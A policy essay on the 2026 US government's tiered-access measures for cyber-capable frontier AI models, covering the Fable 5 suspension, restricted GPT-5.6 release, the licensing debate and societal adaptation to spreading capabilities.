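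On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency would use the benchmark to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got the model, and to choose those partners together with the government.

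The order said that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing. It also told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The benchmark tests only cyber capabilities, so a model dangerous only in biology would not be covered.

Ten days later, on June 12, the government went well beyond a voluntary framework. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had launched three days earlier, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. RUSI quotes the justification as concern over technologies "essential to the national security of the United States". According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter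 gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

Nationality is a poor way to assign a tier. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal would have kept access while a British hospital lost it. The government probably used nationality because export controls were the legal tool available.

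On June 26 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol but, at the government's request, released it only to a small group. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that the group consisted of about 20 customers, all approved by the administration. OpenAI said the model didn't cross its risk threshold but acknowledged that combining the model with other tools might create unforeseen risks.

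Later that day Anthropic announced that it could restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline. This makes some sense if officials trusted a short list of users more than they trusted Fable's classifiers, though it looks backwards if the aim is to restrict the more dangerous model.

The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick publicly confirmed the change. Users worldwide began to regain access to Fable 5 on July 1, 19 days after the suspension. On July 8 the administration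 reportedly allowed OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 broadly.

The Trump administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies can submit closed models for review, and that the text explicitly avoids restricting open models after release. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never going to be "the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two advanced Chinese models. It may slow the companies that cooperate without affecting the developers most likely to publish equivalent models.

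### The case against the suspension

Alex Stamos, a Stanford University security expert and an executive at the AI security company Corridor, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research on Fable 5. The Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that he found no risks that weren't also present in other public models, including Chinese ones. He said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action had a factual basis.

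Anthropic tested other models and reached the same conclusion as Stamos about the flaws in the demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but others can check the claim by testing the same models. On this evidence, suspending Fable 5 barely reduced the world's hacking ability.

The government's best defence is that a demonstration may show only part of what a jailbreak can do. A method that gets a model to report minor flaws might, with some work, get it to write serious exploits, and Fable 5 was more capable than the models Anthropic compared it with. Anthropic replied that this jailbreak was narrow, and that no tester had found one that unlocked a wide range of hacking skills. It also pointed out that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. A standard that no model can meet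 is a bad basis for tiers, though the government could reasonably have asked for a few days of testing.

OpenAI complied with the request about GPT-5.6 but objected to making such a process "the long-term default". It argued that the process keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders who need them. OpenAI also loses sales while it waits, but its objection is fair, because a list of 20 customers can't include many of the organisations that have software to protect.

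The restrictions also affect countries that had no say in them. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that British and EU institutions had received or been offered access to restricted cyber models, while most of the world had not. RUSI expects some governments to respond by relying more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. If so, strict American tiers could increase demand for models without tiers.

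### Voluntary review or licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in his August article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The government set the standard, influenced who got early access and decided when the public could have the model. After the action against Anthropic, other companies could hardly treat a request as optional. Conner (2026) repeated the argument in October in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, and noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

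Criticism also comes from outside the left. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement "de facto involuntary licensing" on the day of OpenAI's limited release. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration, views the order more favourably. In its view, companies had already begun giving trusted defenders early access, and the order standardises that practice.

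Both readings fit part of the evidence. The text of the order resembles an industry programme with a government partner. But in June and July two companies waited for official permission before offering their newest models to the public, which for customers has the same effect as a licence. It is hard to judge how well the description fits later releases while the framework is secret.

The legal publication Just Security argued that the administration couldn't lawfully create a formal licensing system without relying on an existing statute or getting a new law from Congress. Export controls gave it a statute to use against Anthropic, but their rules about foreigners don't fit the problem well. The order may still make a better system easier to build. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the order sets up the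 kind of benchmark a mandatory system would need.

Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model. He wants Congress to grant a clear, temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. He warns that without published rules, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

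RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what people can do if they are refused access. Developers now publish their criteria, but a rejected applicant can usually only apply again to the same company. The American framework gives outsiders even less information. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a hacking benchmark would help developers train their models to pass it and might help attackers. The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the general threshold, the time limit for a decision and how to appeal.

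No single body seems well placed to manage tiered access alone. A sensible division would have a legislature set the powers and limits, an independent institute check the tests, and developers vet users and run the filters. Courts could hear complaints from companies and from people who lose access. This would be slower than a letter from the Commerce Department, so the law would also need an emergency procedure that expires after a few weeks.

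### Adapting to capabilities that spread

Some researchers would focus less on who gets a capability and more on reducing the harm it does once people have it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: a capability is developed, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Tiered access acts on the second step, while adaptation takes the spread as given and acts on the last three.

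Proposed measures against attacks on power or water systems are of three kinds. Avoidance makes attacks harder or riskier to attempt, for example through better detection and international agreements on justice. Defence makes attempts less likely to succeed, and includes AI tools for defenders and networks for sharing information. Remedy limits the damage afterwards through backup systems, rapid repairs and compensation. If avoidance halved the number of attacks, defence halved the share that succeed and remedy halved the average damage, the expected damage would fall by 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). Most of these measures would help whether the attacker used a stolen Mythos account, an open-weight model or no AI at all.

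Bernardi and colleagues think models get harder to restrict as training gets cheaper and more developers reach a given level of capability. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A fixed capability threshold would eventually apply to small firms and perhaps to individuals. Regulators could instead restrict only the most capable models at any given time. This would keep the number of developers manageable, but a model with a dangerous ability would leave the restricted tier just because newer models had overtaken it. MAIAM has this problem if "at or near the frontier" means close to the best model at the time.

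Restrictions also take useful capabilities from people who would do good with them. A society that copes better with misuse can more safely let students study virology with a capable model or let developers publish weights. Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement restriction, not replace it, much as countries both cut emissions and prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

*AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that finding and patching flaws is a more effective strategy than tiering access to the leading tools, because attackers still need a flaw to exploit, however capable their models are.

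Patching removes the danger more permanently than any account check, but in 2026 it depended partly on tiering, through Glasswing, and was slow even with that help. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, in most assessments, China either already has similar models or will have them in slightly less than a year. If attackers get such models just as quickly, patching alone leaves the slowest defenders exposed.

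Those defenders often have the least money. *The dual-use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that even if AI improves defence faster than attack, local governments, small organisations and individuals could still end up worse off, because they may lack the tools or expertise to benefit. An attacker can try thousands of weak targets, while each target has to fix its own mix of old software. Adaptation therefore needs public money and staff as well as better models.

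Waiting to see whether adaptation works carries a political risk. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that as the economy, the military and daily life come to depend on AI, restraining it will cause more visible disruption, and public support for continuing may grow. Job losses or serious misuse could push opinion the other way. The paper suggests restricting further development while letting people keep using existing systems, which would make restraint less disruptive and easier to accept. Tiers could likewise limit new capabilities rather than withdraw existing ones. A developer disappoints some customers by withholding a new hacking function at launch, but withdrawing it a year later may break the products and security systems they have built on it.
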